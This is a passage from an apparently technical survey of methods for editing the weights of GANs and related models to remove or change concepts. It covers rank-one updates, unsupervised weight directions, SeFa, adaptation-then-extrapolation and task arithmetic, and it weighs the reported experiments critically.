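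Λ₁ = argmin ‖v\* − f(k\*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖

Here f is the whole layer, including its nonlinear steps. For the layer described above, the search adjusts 2,304 numbers instead of about 1.2 million.

Keeping d is a reasonable approximation, because the keys still enter the layer through the matrix W. But the guarantee of least change no longer holds. For instance, if an edit changes the overall size of an output channel's weights, demodulation rescales that channel everywhere, even at positions whose keys are perpendicular to d.

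An object usually covers many positions, each with its own key. The update can use several directions, and its rank is then the number of directions. To reduce many marked positions to a few directions, Bau and colleagues:

1. multiplied the marked keys by C^(−½), which makes the features of ordinary keys uncorrelated and equally variable;
2. found the directions in which the marked keys were largest, using eigenvectors;
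3. multiplied those directions by C^(−½) again.

With a single marked key, this procedure gives C⁻¹k\* up to scale, as before.

In their main experiments, they used gradient descent to change all the layer's weights and projected the change back onto the allowed directions after every ten steps. They also built an interface for people with no training in machine learning. The user copies a region from one generated image, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places in other images to show where the change should apply. An edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics card.

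### Removing watermarks

The StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes draws text resembling stock-photo watermarks across the middle or along the bottom of the picture. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten generated images and used those marks for two methods. For unit ablation, they ranked units by how strongly each responded in the marked regions, relative to its usual variation, and zeroed the top 30 or 60. For the rank-one update, they computed the direction from the marked regions. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

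| Edit | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units zeroed | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units zeroed | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the rest of the picture. The rank-one update removed the text in both places and, in the published examples, changed little else.

The two methods were not independent, however. The update needed a target value v\*, a pattern for the layer to produce where the text had been, and Bau and colleagues took it from an image whose watermark they had already removed by zeroing 30 units. The experiment therefore shows that a rank-one update can extend one successful ablation to other images. Even that is surprising, because zeroing 30 units is a rank-30 change, which one would expect a rank-one change to imitate only loosely. The comparison would have been cleaner if they had copied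 the target from a church picture that never had a watermark.

The ablation could also have been stronger, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by correlation and not by causal effect.

A count of zero in 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Bau and colleagues also ran StyleGAN2 with truncation, which here moves each intermediate code w halfway towards the average code. Truncation makes the images more typical and less varied, so the result is weaker evidence about unusual churches. They reported no FID or LPIPS for this test, so only a few pictures support the claim of low collateral loss.

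### Replacing domes

They measured collateral loss more carefully when they replaced domes in the same generator, first with pointed spires and then with trees. Across 10,000 images, they used a segmentation network to count how many dome pixels had turned into building (for spires) or tree, and LPIPS to measure how much the rest of each picture had changed. They compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, which did not restrict the direction of the change.

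| Edit | Dome pixels changed to spire | LPIPS elsewhere | Dome pixels changed to tree | LPIPS elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted directions, marked on several images | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Restricted directions, marked on one image | 90.14% | 0.04 | 39.72% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |

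Limiting the edit to one layer does little to protect the rest of the picture, since LPIPS is still 0.29 for spires and 0.45 for trees. Restricting the direction of the edit lowers LPIPS to 0.02 and 0.03. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor results of fine-tuning to overfitting. With millions of weights to adjust, the generator can reproduce a few examples without learning a rule that applies to other images.

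Trees were a harder target than spires. The generator's training images included many churches with spires, but probably none with trees growing out of their towers. But the spire edit had rank 10 and the tree edit had rank one, so the gap between 92% and 49% can't be attributed entirely to how unusual the new object was. For trees, a variant that optimised Λ directly changed more dome pixels (59.43%) but raised LPIPS elsewhere to 0.13.

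The spire edit made pictures somewhat less realistic. People judged the original more realistic than the edited picture 63.8% of the time. They preferred the results of fine-tuning all weights to those of the restricted edit only 27.1% of the time.

The restricted edit did less well in a third test, which aimed to add open-mouthed smiles to faces. It raised the share of smiling faces from 78.37% to only 84.37%, while fine-tuning one layer without the restriction raised it to 90.94%. But the unrestricted edit changed the rest of the face far more, with an LPIPS of 0.30 against 0.04 for the restricted edit.

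### What replaces the removed content

Setting a value to zero worked in the small example, but a generator has to draw something in every part of the picture, so removing a concept means choosing a replacement. When Bau and colleagues removed the main windows from churches, the generator drew a blank wall or a wall with different details. A rank-ten edit removed trees standing in front of buildings and revealed the buildings behind them, but the generator could still draw trees beside a building. This edit is useful for clearing a view, but it wouldn't be enough for someone who wanted no trees at all.

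A rank-one edit made from one pair of earrings also removed earrings of other kinds, on heads in other poses. Eyeglasses required a rank-three edit and were not completely removed. Most of the frames disappeared and the generator drew plausible eyes and cheeks, but some faces kept the side arms of the glasses. The distortion of the skin behind the lenses also remained.

These traces remain because the edit changes the response to keys from the marked regions, while the side arms and the bent outline of the face probably have different keys. *PandA* (2022), which edits feature maps in chosen regions of a GAN's image, reports that removing a tree can similarly leave its shadow on the ground. An eyeglasses classifier may miss such remnants, so a count of images without glasses can overstate how much the edit removed.

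Bau and colleagues did not count how often any of these four edits succeeded. For each edit, they showed the 12 images, out of 1,000, that responded most strongly to the edit's direction. These images show well what the edit does, but we can't tell from them how often the generator still draws glasses or earrings whose keys lie further from the direction.

### Choosing the layer

The memory view works only if a layer's positions are fairly independent, so that a value produces the same thing whatever surrounds it. To check this, Bau and colleagues took a small patch of a layer's output, set everything around it to zero, and ran the later layers. They used FID to compare the resulting image patches with same-sized crops from complete images. By this test, the most suitable layers were 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2 and the fourth onwards in Progressive GAN.

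This narrows the choice of layer but doesn't settle it. They edited the seventh convolutional layer for domes and the ninth for smiles. In a kitchen generator, they changed the relation between windows and tabletop reflections so that adding bright windows made the reflections dimmer instead of brighter. For that edit, they tried every layer and chose layer 6 because it had the lowest error.

Later researchers also relied on trial and error. In *CreativeGAN*, Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021) used rank-15 edits to make unusual parts appear across the bicycles generated by a StyleGAN2 model. They judged by eye that layer 6 was best for frames and layer 8 for handlebars. New handlebars left the rest of the bicycle nearly unchanged, but new frames often distorted the wheels slightly, and one extreme frame caused some saddles to disappear. Rashad and colleagues suspected that the generator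 represents frames and wheels together. If so, editing a different layer might help, but no choice of direction within layer 6 could separate them completely.

### Limits of the direction constraint

Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, tested the 2020 method on a different kind of edit. They applied it to StyleGAN3, a later generator in the same family, using ten images in which a user had stretched or bent part of a cat, horse or house. The method kept the rest of the picture fairly stable, with an LPIPS of 0.10 for cats at rank one, but the shapes did not change, and raising the rank to 50 made almost no difference. The method's objective suits edits that copy a feature pattern the generator already produces to a new place. Removal is usually an edit of this kind, since it fills the space with patterns the generator already has, such as walls or bare skin.

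The same experiments weaken the case for restricting changes to the weights. Wang and colleagues trained the generator to match the edited images directly, and made more examples by combining each shape with random colours and textures. Updating all the weights then gave results as good as a rank-50 update to one layer, or better. For cats, updating all the weights gave an LPIPS of 0.28 in the edited region and 0.07 outside it, compared with 0.30 and 0.08 for the rank-50 update. Fine-tuning all the weights had failed badly in the dome test, perhaps because the examples were too few and too alike. The rank-50 update still needed less storage. It took up 0.6 MB, while a full set of weights took about 60 MB.

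### Editing classifiers by the same rule

A classifier takes an image and returns a label, so an edit can stop it from relying on a feature but can't remove anything from a picture. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) used the rank-one update to make such an edit in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They started with an image and an altered copy, such as a road and the same road covered with snow texture. The altered copy supplied the keys and the original supplied the values, so after the edit the classifier should process a snowy road as if it were an ordinary road.

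An edit using one such pair, which showed a police van, reduced errors on real photographs of other vehicles in snow, while fine-tuning on the same pair did not. The edit had small side effects. Accuracy on 246 test images that contained snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images.

Santurkar and colleagues' second test is closer to watermark removal. A paper label reading "iPod" made CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classify a teapot or a mug as an iPod. They used one pair of images to edit the model so that it treated the handwritten or typed word as a blank label. This corrected every such error in their test on six kinds of household object. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of the errors, but the model then began to label other images "teapot", the class of the image used for fine-tuning.

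Classifiers have a right answer for each image, so the effect of each part of the method was easy to measure. Removing the rank restriction made the edit considerably less effective, as in the dome test. Editing later layers worked better than editing earlier ones. Including the whole image in the objective, rather than only the marked region, also helped, possibly because the unmarked positions then act as examples of what should stay the same.

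Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) question the use of a fixed late layer in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. They repaired classifiers trained to give a wrong label whenever a small trigger appears in the image. They compared each image containing the trigger with a clean version and estimated how much editing each layer would reduce the difference in the output. They then edited the layer with the highest estimate and repeated the process.

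On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.94% of images before the repair. With one clean image, editing only the final layer reduced this to 2.57%, and choosing the layer each time reduced it to 1.34%. Fine-tuning on 20 clean images reduced it only to 13.22%. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, choosing the layer cut the rate from 3.01% to 1.61% but lowered overall accuracy further, from 67.87% to 66.77%. Since the procedure can edit a different layer in each round, some of the gain may come from editing several layers rather than finding the right one. Yang and colleagues did not test generators, and their estimate requires a clean and a corrupted version of the same input. For a GAN, the same picture before and after ablation might serve as that pair.

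Marking regions by hand is another drawback. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) criticises earlier methods for requiring object masks and image-by-image corrections, and instead shifts a classifier's representation of a whole class. By late 2026, researchers were also using language models to edit weights. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote edits to the weights of trained classifiers in more than 2,600 scored attempts. The edits lowered test accuracy no matter how the classifiers had been trained, and nobody has yet repeated the study on generative models.

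### From image positions to words

The update is most widely used outside GANs. Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT language models, where the key represents the subject of a sentence and the value represents a fact about it. One edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. They could use the exact formula for Λ because the matrix they edited has no nonlinear step after it within its layer. They estimated C from Wikipedia text. Later versions spread an edit over several layers, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts one of these to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Researchers disagree about whether finding where a fact is stored helps to choose which layer to edit.

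Related formulas remove concepts from text-to-image diffusion models. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) changes the matrices that process the prompt, so that an artist's name or "garbage truck" retrieves the value of another concept. It minimizes a least-squares sum with terms for the new association and for preserving chosen concepts, so the new association doesn't have to hold exactly. This makes it easy to edit many concepts at once. MACE, a method of this family, removes up to 100, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses the same kind of sum and also makes the edited matrices sparse, meaning most of their entries are zero.

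In these models the key comes from a word, so an engineer can get it by typing the concept's name. The church and face generators take no text, so someone has to notice the concept in generated images and mark where it appears. The marked keys may not cover the concept's other forms.

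## Finding directions in the weights without naming a concept first

Rank-one editing starts from a chosen concept. In 2020, Cherepkov and colleagues instead searched the weights of StyleGAN2 generators for directions that change every picture in the same recognisable way, and only then looked at the pictures to see what each direction did. The search needs no labelled images.

They looked for 64 directions at a time, ξ₁ to ξ₆₄, all in the same layer, and tried three search methods.

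### Training a second network to recognise the shifts

The first method adapts one by Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, who looked for directions in the latent codes. Its premise is that good directions have effects that are easy to distinguish. A random direction usually changes several things at once, so its effect overlaps with those of other random directions. Training repeats four steps:

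1. Draw a latent code z, one of the 64 directions k, and a distance t between −T and T.
2. Generate one image from z with the original weights and another with the weights θ + tξ_k.
3. Pass both images to a second network, the reconstructor R, which outputs a predicted direction k̂ and a predicted distance t̂.
4. Adjust both R and the directions to reduce the prediction error.

The objective is

min E[L_cl(k, k̂) + λL_r(t, t̂)]

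where the minimum is over R and all 64 directions. L_cl is the cross-entropy, which is high when R gives the correct direction a low probability, and L_r is the absolute error in the distance. Cherepkov and colleagues set λ to 0.0025 and T to 3,500, which makes the two terms about equal at the start. Guessing at random among 64 directions gives a cross-entropy of ln 64, or about 4.2. Always predicting t = 0 gives an average error of 1,750, which contributes about 4.4.

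Without the second term, a direction could turn every image into the same picture. R would identify that direction easily, but the direction would be useless for editing. The second term penalises it because R cannot work out the size of the shift from a picture that is always the same. Each direction must also have length one. When Voynov and Babenko did not fix the length, their directions grew very long, and long shifts made most images look almost the same.

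### Limiting the shifts to singular values

For a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, 64 directions covering the whole kernel would contain about 75 million numbers. Cherepkov and colleagues reduced this with a singular value decomposition. They flattened the kernel into a matrix W, which here has 4,608 rows and 256 columns, and split it into a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₂₅₆u₂₅₆v₂₅₆ᵀ

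Each uᵢ is a pattern of input features over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and each vᵢ is a mixture of output channels. The singular value σᵢ sets how strongly the layer connects the two. The method keeps every uᵢ and vᵢ fixed and learns only how much to add to each σᵢ, so each direction has 256 numbers and the 64 directions together have 16,384.

Changing one singular value is a rank-one update, but nobody chooses its vectors to match a concept. They come from the kernel itself.

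The idea came from Robb, Chu and colleagues (2020). In *Few-Shot Adaptation of Generative Adversarial Networks*, they adapted StyleGAN2 to a new kind of picture using 5 to 100 examples. They trained about 16,000 singular values in the generator and discriminator, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains 59 million weights. They also increased the three largest singular values in several layers of a face generator. In an early layer this changed the height, width and size of the face, and in the last layer it changed saturation, contrast and colour balance.

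Singular values seem to be useful mainly as coordinates to search in, rather than as separate controls for nameable things. When Cherepkov and colleagues changed one singular value at a time, as a baseline, the pictures became much less realistic.

In adaptation, the examples determine what changes, but the search for directions has no such target. Newer adaptation methods still limit the change in a similar way. *EndoFSA* (2026), for example, adapts a generator of normal endoscopy images to produce abnormal ones by freezing its weights and training rank-constrained adjustments to them.

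### Finding the directions that change images most

The second method looks for the weight shifts that change pictures most, as measured by LPIPS. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, had done this for latent codes. For a small weight shift α, the average squared LPIPS distance d² between the original and shifted images is approximately

E[d²(G_θ(z), G_{θ+α}(z))] ≈ ½ αᵀHα

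H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to α, taken at α = 0. The formula has no constant or linear term because the distance is zero at α = 0 and can't be negative. Among shifts of equal length, the one along the leading eigenvector of H changes the images most.

For the layer above, H would have about 1.4 trillion entries, so Cherepkov and colleagues never computed it. Instead, they took the gradient g(a) of the average squared distance at α = a, started from a random vector v, and repeated the update

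v ← [g(εv) − g(−εv)] / (2ε‖v‖)

with ε = 0.1. The difference between the two gradients is approximately proportional to Hv, so each update multiplies v by H and rescales it. The part of v along each eigenvector grows in proportion to its eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvector gradually takes over. This procedure is known as power iteration.

They used ten updates, which they found sufficient. If one eigenvalue is twice another, ten updates amplify its eigenvector 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much as the other. If it is only 10% larger, the ratio is 2.6, so the result may mix eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues. To find each further eigenvector, they repeated the procedure while removing any part of v that lay along those already found. They computed 64 eigenvectors this way, averaging the gradients over 512 latent codes.

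The third method combines the other two. It first finds the leading eigenvectors, then trains a reconstructor to find mixtures of them whose effects are easy to distinguish. This restricts the search to shifts with large visible effects.

None of the three methods labels the directions it finds, so a person takes a few latent codes, views the images as t goes from −T to T, and keeps the directions whose effect is realistic and makes sense. Checking 64 directions in one layer takes only several minutes, but each layer of each generator needs its own check. *SCALEX* (2025) identifies manual inspection as an obstacle to using unsupervised directions for large-scale analysis.

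### What the directions do

Cherepkov and colleagues searched generators of faces, cars, horses and churches and found directions for nose length, the distance between the eyes, wheel size, wheel rotation and the position of a horse's legs. In the horse generator, early layers controlled overall size and leg length, and middle layers controlled head size and body thickness. Later layers changed local colours, such as greenery, white legs and shadows, and the last layers they examined changed the lighting or made the horse redder.

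To compare the methods, they searched the fourth layer of the horse generator for 64 directions with each and labelled the results by hand.

| Method | Effects found |
|---|---|
| One singular value at a time | Thickness |
| Reconstructor | Thickness, rotation, distance between legs |
| LPIPS Hessian | Thickness, rotation, head size, body-to-head proportion, vertical shift |
| Hybrid | Thickness, rotation, distance between legs, body-to-head proportion, head rotation, belly size |

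The hybrid found the most effects, but its 64 directions produced only six named ones. Cherepkov and colleagues judged its visual quality the best. It missed head size and vertical shift, though, and they recommend running all three methods.

They also measured FID as each method changed wheel size, the only effect that all four methods had found in cars. They scaled the shifts by hand so that the largest shift gave the same wheel size for every method. Changing a single singular value gave the worst FID, and none of the other three methods was clearly best.

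The effects were mostly local. For two directions in the face generator, Cherepkov and colleagues averaged the squared pixel change over 1,600 latent codes and 20 shift distances. Changing the nose length also affected the eyes and mouth slightly, because a very long nose covers parts of them. Averaging over many faces could hide large changes in a few faces. In a wheel-rotation example, only the areas around the wheels changed.

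### Could a latent shift do the same?

Cherepkov and colleagues argued that their weight directions produce effects that changes to latent codes cannot. To test this, they looked for a single latent shift h that would reproduce the effect of a weight shift ξ:

min over h of E‖G_θ(z + h) − G_{θ+ξ}(z)‖²

For wheel size, shifting z, the intermediate code w, or the activations entering the edited layer all failed. For face width, the size of a horse's head and a building effect labelled "plane walls", shifts in an extended space with a separate w for each layer also failed.

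But h had to be the same for every image. Leaving demodulation aside, a weight shift changes the layer's output by t(ξ ∗ x), where x is the layer's input, so the change differs between images and between positions. Changing the layer's output separately for each image could reproduce the weight edit exactly. The experiment shows that constant shifts in the spaces tested cannot produce these effects, which is a narrower result than the claim.

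A later test by Wang and colleagues let the latent code vary. They searched for the code that best reproduced one generated cat that a user had strongly warped. The search produced only a cat with bigger eyes, while an update to the weights matched the warped shape. This is good evidence that changing the latent code can't reproduce extreme shapes, but it may not apply to a much more ordinary picture, such as a car with larger wheels.

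The original test left out StyleGAN2's style channels. In *StyleDomain*, Alanov, Titov and colleagues (2022) added the same shift to about 6,000 style values in every image. This shift alone made a face-photograph generator produce sketches, with a quality score of 0.193, compared with 0.208 for tuning all 30.3 million weights. The gap was larger for a cartoon style taken from a single picture, where the shift scored 0.627 and full tuning scored 0.713. More distant targets, such as dogs and cats, also required changes to a convolutional block. A style shift might therefore be able to change wheel size too.

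Editing a generator's weights can produce images that the original generator's latent codes can't, but many removals don't need this. A face generator already draws plenty of faces without glasses, so some of its latent codes produce the desired pictures. The difference matters when removing something like wheels, which appear on practically every car in the training data.

### Latent directions computed from the weights

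Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced SeFa, which finds latent directions from the weights without searching through images. It uses the first linear map that acts on the latent code, y = Az + b. Moving z by αn changes y by αAn, whatever z is. SeFa selects the unit vectors n that make ‖An‖² largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. In StyleGAN, A is the map from w to the styles of one or more layers. The calculation takes less than a second, and according to *OptGAN* (2022) it is approximately a principal component analysis of the weights.

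SeFa moves the latent codes and leaves the weights unchanged. An engineer could make a constant shift of w permanent by changing the bias b to b + αAn in every layer that takes w as input. This would shift w by the same amount for every image, including those that never contained the concept.

Shen and Zhou's results for eyeglasses are discouraging for removal. In a Progressive GAN trained on celebrity faces, the SeFa direction closest to eyeglasses changed a classifier's glasses score by only 0.09 and its gender score by 0.55. These were the same scores as for the direction they used for gender. A supervised method, trained on labelled images, changed the glasses score by 0.24, though it also changed the gender score by 0.37. Shen and Zhou explained that glasses are too small a variation for SeFa to pick out. They did remove glasses from some real photographs using a StyleGAN trained on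 other faces, so the outcome depends on the generator.

### Using the directions for removal

Searching for large changes also makes rare concepts hard to find in the weights. The StyleGAN2 church generator drew watermarks across the middle of 64 in 1,000 pictures. A direction that only removed these watermarks would leave 93.6% of pictures unchanged. Its average squared LPIPS would be about the same as if it changed every picture a quarter as much, since √0.064 is about 0.25. The reconstructor has a similar problem, because it can't estimate the distance t from two identical pictures.

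Wang and Ponce found that the eigenvalues of their LPIPS Hessians in latent space spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. In BigGAN, which generates 1,000 kinds of object, the leading eigenvectors controlled head direction, closeness and size, while lower-ranked ones controlled the background and shading. A search that keeps only the top 64 eigenvectors could easily miss a concept that has a small effect on the image.

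Most of the weight directions that Cherepkov and colleagues found change the size, shape or position of something that stays in the picture. None of the eight effects in the table deletes a part of the horse. However, one direction in a later layer, which they labelled "background removal", clears away what surrounds an object. Voynov and Babenko had found a similar direction in BigGAN's latent space. Neither group reported how much background remained across a large sample.

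Shrinking a part may be a poor way to delete it. FID rose much faster when wheels shrank than when they grew, and Cherepkov and colleagues suggested that this is because the training data contain cars with large wheels but none without wheels. They saw the same pattern for noses, since tiny noses are rarer than long ones. This fits the earlier finding that ablation shrank the chairs in conference rooms but rarely removed them.

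The rise in FID doesn't by itself show that the pictures looked broken, because the comparison set consists of cars with wheels, and the dataset probably has no cars without them.

A fixed shift is also an imprecise way to delete a concept, because a t large enough to eliminate the largest wheels may distort cars whose wheels were small to begin with. Cherepkov and colleagues didn't try to eliminate wheels completely or measure how many remained.

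The biggest limitation for removal is that the search can't target a particular concept. An engineer who wants to remove eyeglasses can search more layers or increase the number of directions, and could also replace the manual check with a classifier that counts glasses after each shift. The classifier would find the best of the available directions, but it couldn't supply one the search had missed.

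### Later searches with prompts and labels

Recent work on meaningful weight directions has mostly used diffusion models. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a text prompt such as "picture of a monster". It generates about 5,000 images, passes them through CLIP, and finds the principal components of the resulting features, which are the directions in which the features vary most. For each component, it trains a low-rank change to the weights that moves the features of generated images in that direction.

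The method finds 64 directions in under two hours on one graphics card. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each direction by comparing images before and after the change. The user can restrict the search to a subject through the prompt but can't choose which variations it returns. Gandikota and colleagues tested whether the directions made images more varied, but did not test removal. People found the images more diverse than the base model's in 72.4% of comparisons.

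Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025) present a successor to SeFa for diffusion models in *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing*. They compute eigenvectors from a model's attention weights and find directions for age, gender and expression. Their method shifts the features during generation and, like SeFa, leaves the weights unchanged.

With labels, researchers can find a weight direction for a specific attribute. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes about 65,000 copies of one diffusion model, each fine-tuned to draw one synthetic person using its own adapter, a small low-rank change to the weights. A linear classifier trained on the adapters and their labels gives a direction for an attribute, and moving an adapter along that direction edits the person the model draws. *W2T* (2026) reports that a model can recognise some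 facial attributes from adapter weights alone.

This approach can delete content. In *Adapters as Data* (November 2026), Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues fitted a direction for baldness to the weights of about 5,700 of these adapters, although only 2.5% of the full collection carried that label. Moving an adapter along this direction made the hairline recede until the person was bald, while skin tone and expression stayed the same. They also added eyeglasses by editing a compressed representation of the weights, which another network had learned. Edits were generally cleaner when the direction was better at separating adapters with and without the attribute in a test set. The scores for this separation may be somewhat too high, because the full collection covers only 9,256 distinct people and adapters for the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

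Each of these edits changes one person in one adapter, and finding the direction takes thousands of labelled adapters. Someone with a single GAN doesn't have these, but can get a direction for a chosen concept by fine-tuning one copy of the generator on images that contain the concept.

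## The direction between the original generator and one trained on the concept

*Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary and colleagues, final version February 2025) first fine-tunes a copy of the generator until it produces mainly images of the unwanted concept. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives a direction that makes the concept more common, so moving the original weights the opposite way should make it rarer.

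### Training a copy on the negative samples

Tiwary and colleagues copy the original generator, with weights θ_G, and the original discriminator. They train the copies against each other with the usual adversarial loss, but with the negative samples in place of the training images. If these samples are faces with glasses, the discriminator learns to score faces without glasses as fake, and the generator learns to draw glasses on more of its faces. The trained copy is the adapted generator, with weights θ_N. In a toy test with points in a plane instead of images, the original generator produced eight clusters. After training on samples from two of them, the copy produced only those two.

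The negative samples come from the 1,000 generated images that a classifier sorted, so there may be only a few dozen. Sorting errors matter more when the concept is rare. The classifier for celebrity faces had a test accuracy of 91.93% on facial attributes. If 50 of 1,000 faces wore glasses and the classifier got 8% of each group wrong, it would find 46 of the 50 but also pick 76 faces without glasses, so most of the "negative" samples would lack the concept. The error rate for glasses is probably much lower, because they are easy to see, but this could be a problem for subtler features.

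### Elastic weight consolidation

A generator with millions of weights can memorise 50 images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation*, adapted a face generator to ten paintings by one artist. When nothing restrained the weights, they moved far from their starting values within a few hundred steps, and the generator produced near copies of the ten paintings. If this happened during negative adaptation, the difference between θ_N and θ_G would represent 50 particular faces rather than glasses.

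Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had developed for classifiers, makes it costly to change the weights that matter most. It adds this penalty to the loss:

L_adapt = λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_G,i)²

The sum runs over all weights, λ sets the overall strength, and F_i is the Fisher information of weight i:

F_i = E[−∂²L/∂θ_i²]

where L is the log-likelihood of a set of images under the generator, and the derivative is taken at θ_G. F_i is large if a small change to the weight would make those images much less likely. Moving a weight with F = 10 by a given distance costs 100 times as much as moving one with F = 0.1. A GAN doesn't provide a likelihood, so Li and colleagues estimated it from the discriminator's output on generated images.

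To check that F picks out the right weights, they fine-tuned a small five-layer face generator on about 80,000 emoji, enough to make memorising unlikely. The weights in the last layer changed least, relative to their size, and also had the highest average F. With only ten examples, the penalty preserved most of the original variety. They measured variety with LPIPS, which was 0.46 for the original generator and 0.40 after adaptation, compared with 0.15 and 0.21 for two other few-shot methods.

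Tiwary and colleagues set λ to 5 × 10⁸. Their printed formula for the weight penalty leaves out the square. As printed, the penalty would become negative whenever a weight fell below its original value, so training could lower the loss without limit by reducing the weights. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they cite Li and colleagues for the method. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, Varun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers and others, includes the square in its weight penalty. It replaces Fisher information with an estimated variance for each weight, partly because Fisher information takes a lot of computation.

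The formulas also differ in the images they use for F. Li and colleagues compute it on images from the original generator in general, while Tiwary and colleagues define it on the negative samples. The second definition may therefore give little protection to weights that matter mainly for faces without glasses, which are the faces to preserve.

### Why train several copies

Tiwary and colleagues repeat the adaptation k times, starting from θ_G each time, but don't report the value of k. Each copy ends at a different θ_N because the latent codes are random and the samples come in a different order. They draw on deep ensembles, in which several separately trained networks represent the range of weight settings that fit the data. Many settings produce mainly images with glasses, and a single copy gives only one of them.

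Training several copies on the concept could also help separate it from changes specific to one training run. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes a method by Kim and colleagues that fine-tunes several copies of a model with different training settings. The method keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in every copy and subtracts them from the original weights.

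### Moving away from the adapted generator

Extrapolation moves the original weights in a straight line away from θ_N:

θ(t) = θ_G + t(θ_G − θ_N)

This gives the adapted generator at t = −1 and the original at t = 0. At t = 1, the weights are as far from the original as the adapted generator's weights are, but in the opposite direction. For example, if adaptation raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, t = 1 lowers it to 0.38. Values of t between −1 and 0 interpolate between the two trained generators, while positive values extrapolate to weights that no training has produced. Once θ_N is trained, trying a new t takes only one multiplication and one addition per weight.

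For small changes in the weights, a network's output changes almost linearly, so reversing a weight change that adds glasses should reverse its effect on each image. But a latent code that already gives a face with glasses may give nearly the same face after adaptation, which leaves no change in the pixels to reverse. A plausible but untested explanation for how the reversal could still remove these glasses is that adaptation strengthens an internal signal for glasses in every face, and later layers draw glasses only where the signal is strong enough. Reversing the weight change would then weaken the signal in every face, including those that already had glasses.

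### Why the two generators stay comparable

Subtracting one generator's weights from another's makes sense only if each weight has roughly the same function in both. In *StyleAlign*, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) studied how far this holds after fine-tuning. They trained copies of a StyleGAN2 face generator on cartoons, painted portraits and dogs, then reset one part of each copy at a time to its original weights. Resetting the convolutions that produce the image changed the output most, while resetting the mapping network, which turns z into w, changed it only slightly. A given z therefore leads to nearly the same w in the original generator and the copy.

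Many style channels also kept their function. In the original generator, 260 channels each controlled a single region, such as the nose or the hair. In the portrait generator, 96 of them still controlled the same region, and none had moved to a different one. Two face generators trained from different random starting weights had much less in common. Fine-tuning a generator to draw more glasses changes its subject less than fine-tuning it to draw portraits, so we should expect at least as much alignment with the original.

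Wu and colleagues also blended the weights of two related generators, along with the latent codes, and the pictures changed smoothly from a dog into a cat. This result supports interpolating between t = −1 and t = 0, but it provides little evidence about positive t, where removal takes place.

Only 2 of the 41 channels that controlled human ears kept a similar function in the dog generator. But when Wu and colleagues trained that generator on human faces again, 20 of the 41 regained their function, far more than chance similarity would explain. The controls had become inactive but had not disappeared. An extrapolated generator might likewise stop drawing glasses but keep much of what it needs to draw them, in which case a little further training could bring them back.

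A straight line between the weights of two networks usually fails if the networks don't share a starting point. Two separately trained networks can do the same job with their channels in a different order, in which case mixing their weights combines unrelated features. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found low-loss paths between separately trained diffusion models only when they moved a few layers at a time and retrained after each step, and failed when they moved all the layers at once.

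### Subtracting fine-tuning in other networks

The best evidence for positive t comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They call the difference between fine-tuned and original weights a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned network, and subtracting a multiple of it is extrapolation. They tested this on CLIP, using eight image-recognition tasks such as identifying cars and traffic signs. For each task, they fine-tuned a copy, subtracted its task vector, and checked ImageNet accuracy to see what else had changed. These are the averages for the largest of the three CLIP models they tested:

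| Edit | Accuracy on the task to forget | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Random direction, same size in each layer | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Training to do worse on the task | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |

Subtracting the task vector reduced ImageNet accuracy no more than moving the weights in a random direction did, but it removed far more of the model's ability to do the task. The step size was chosen using held-out data, which lets an engineer stop before the damage becomes serious.

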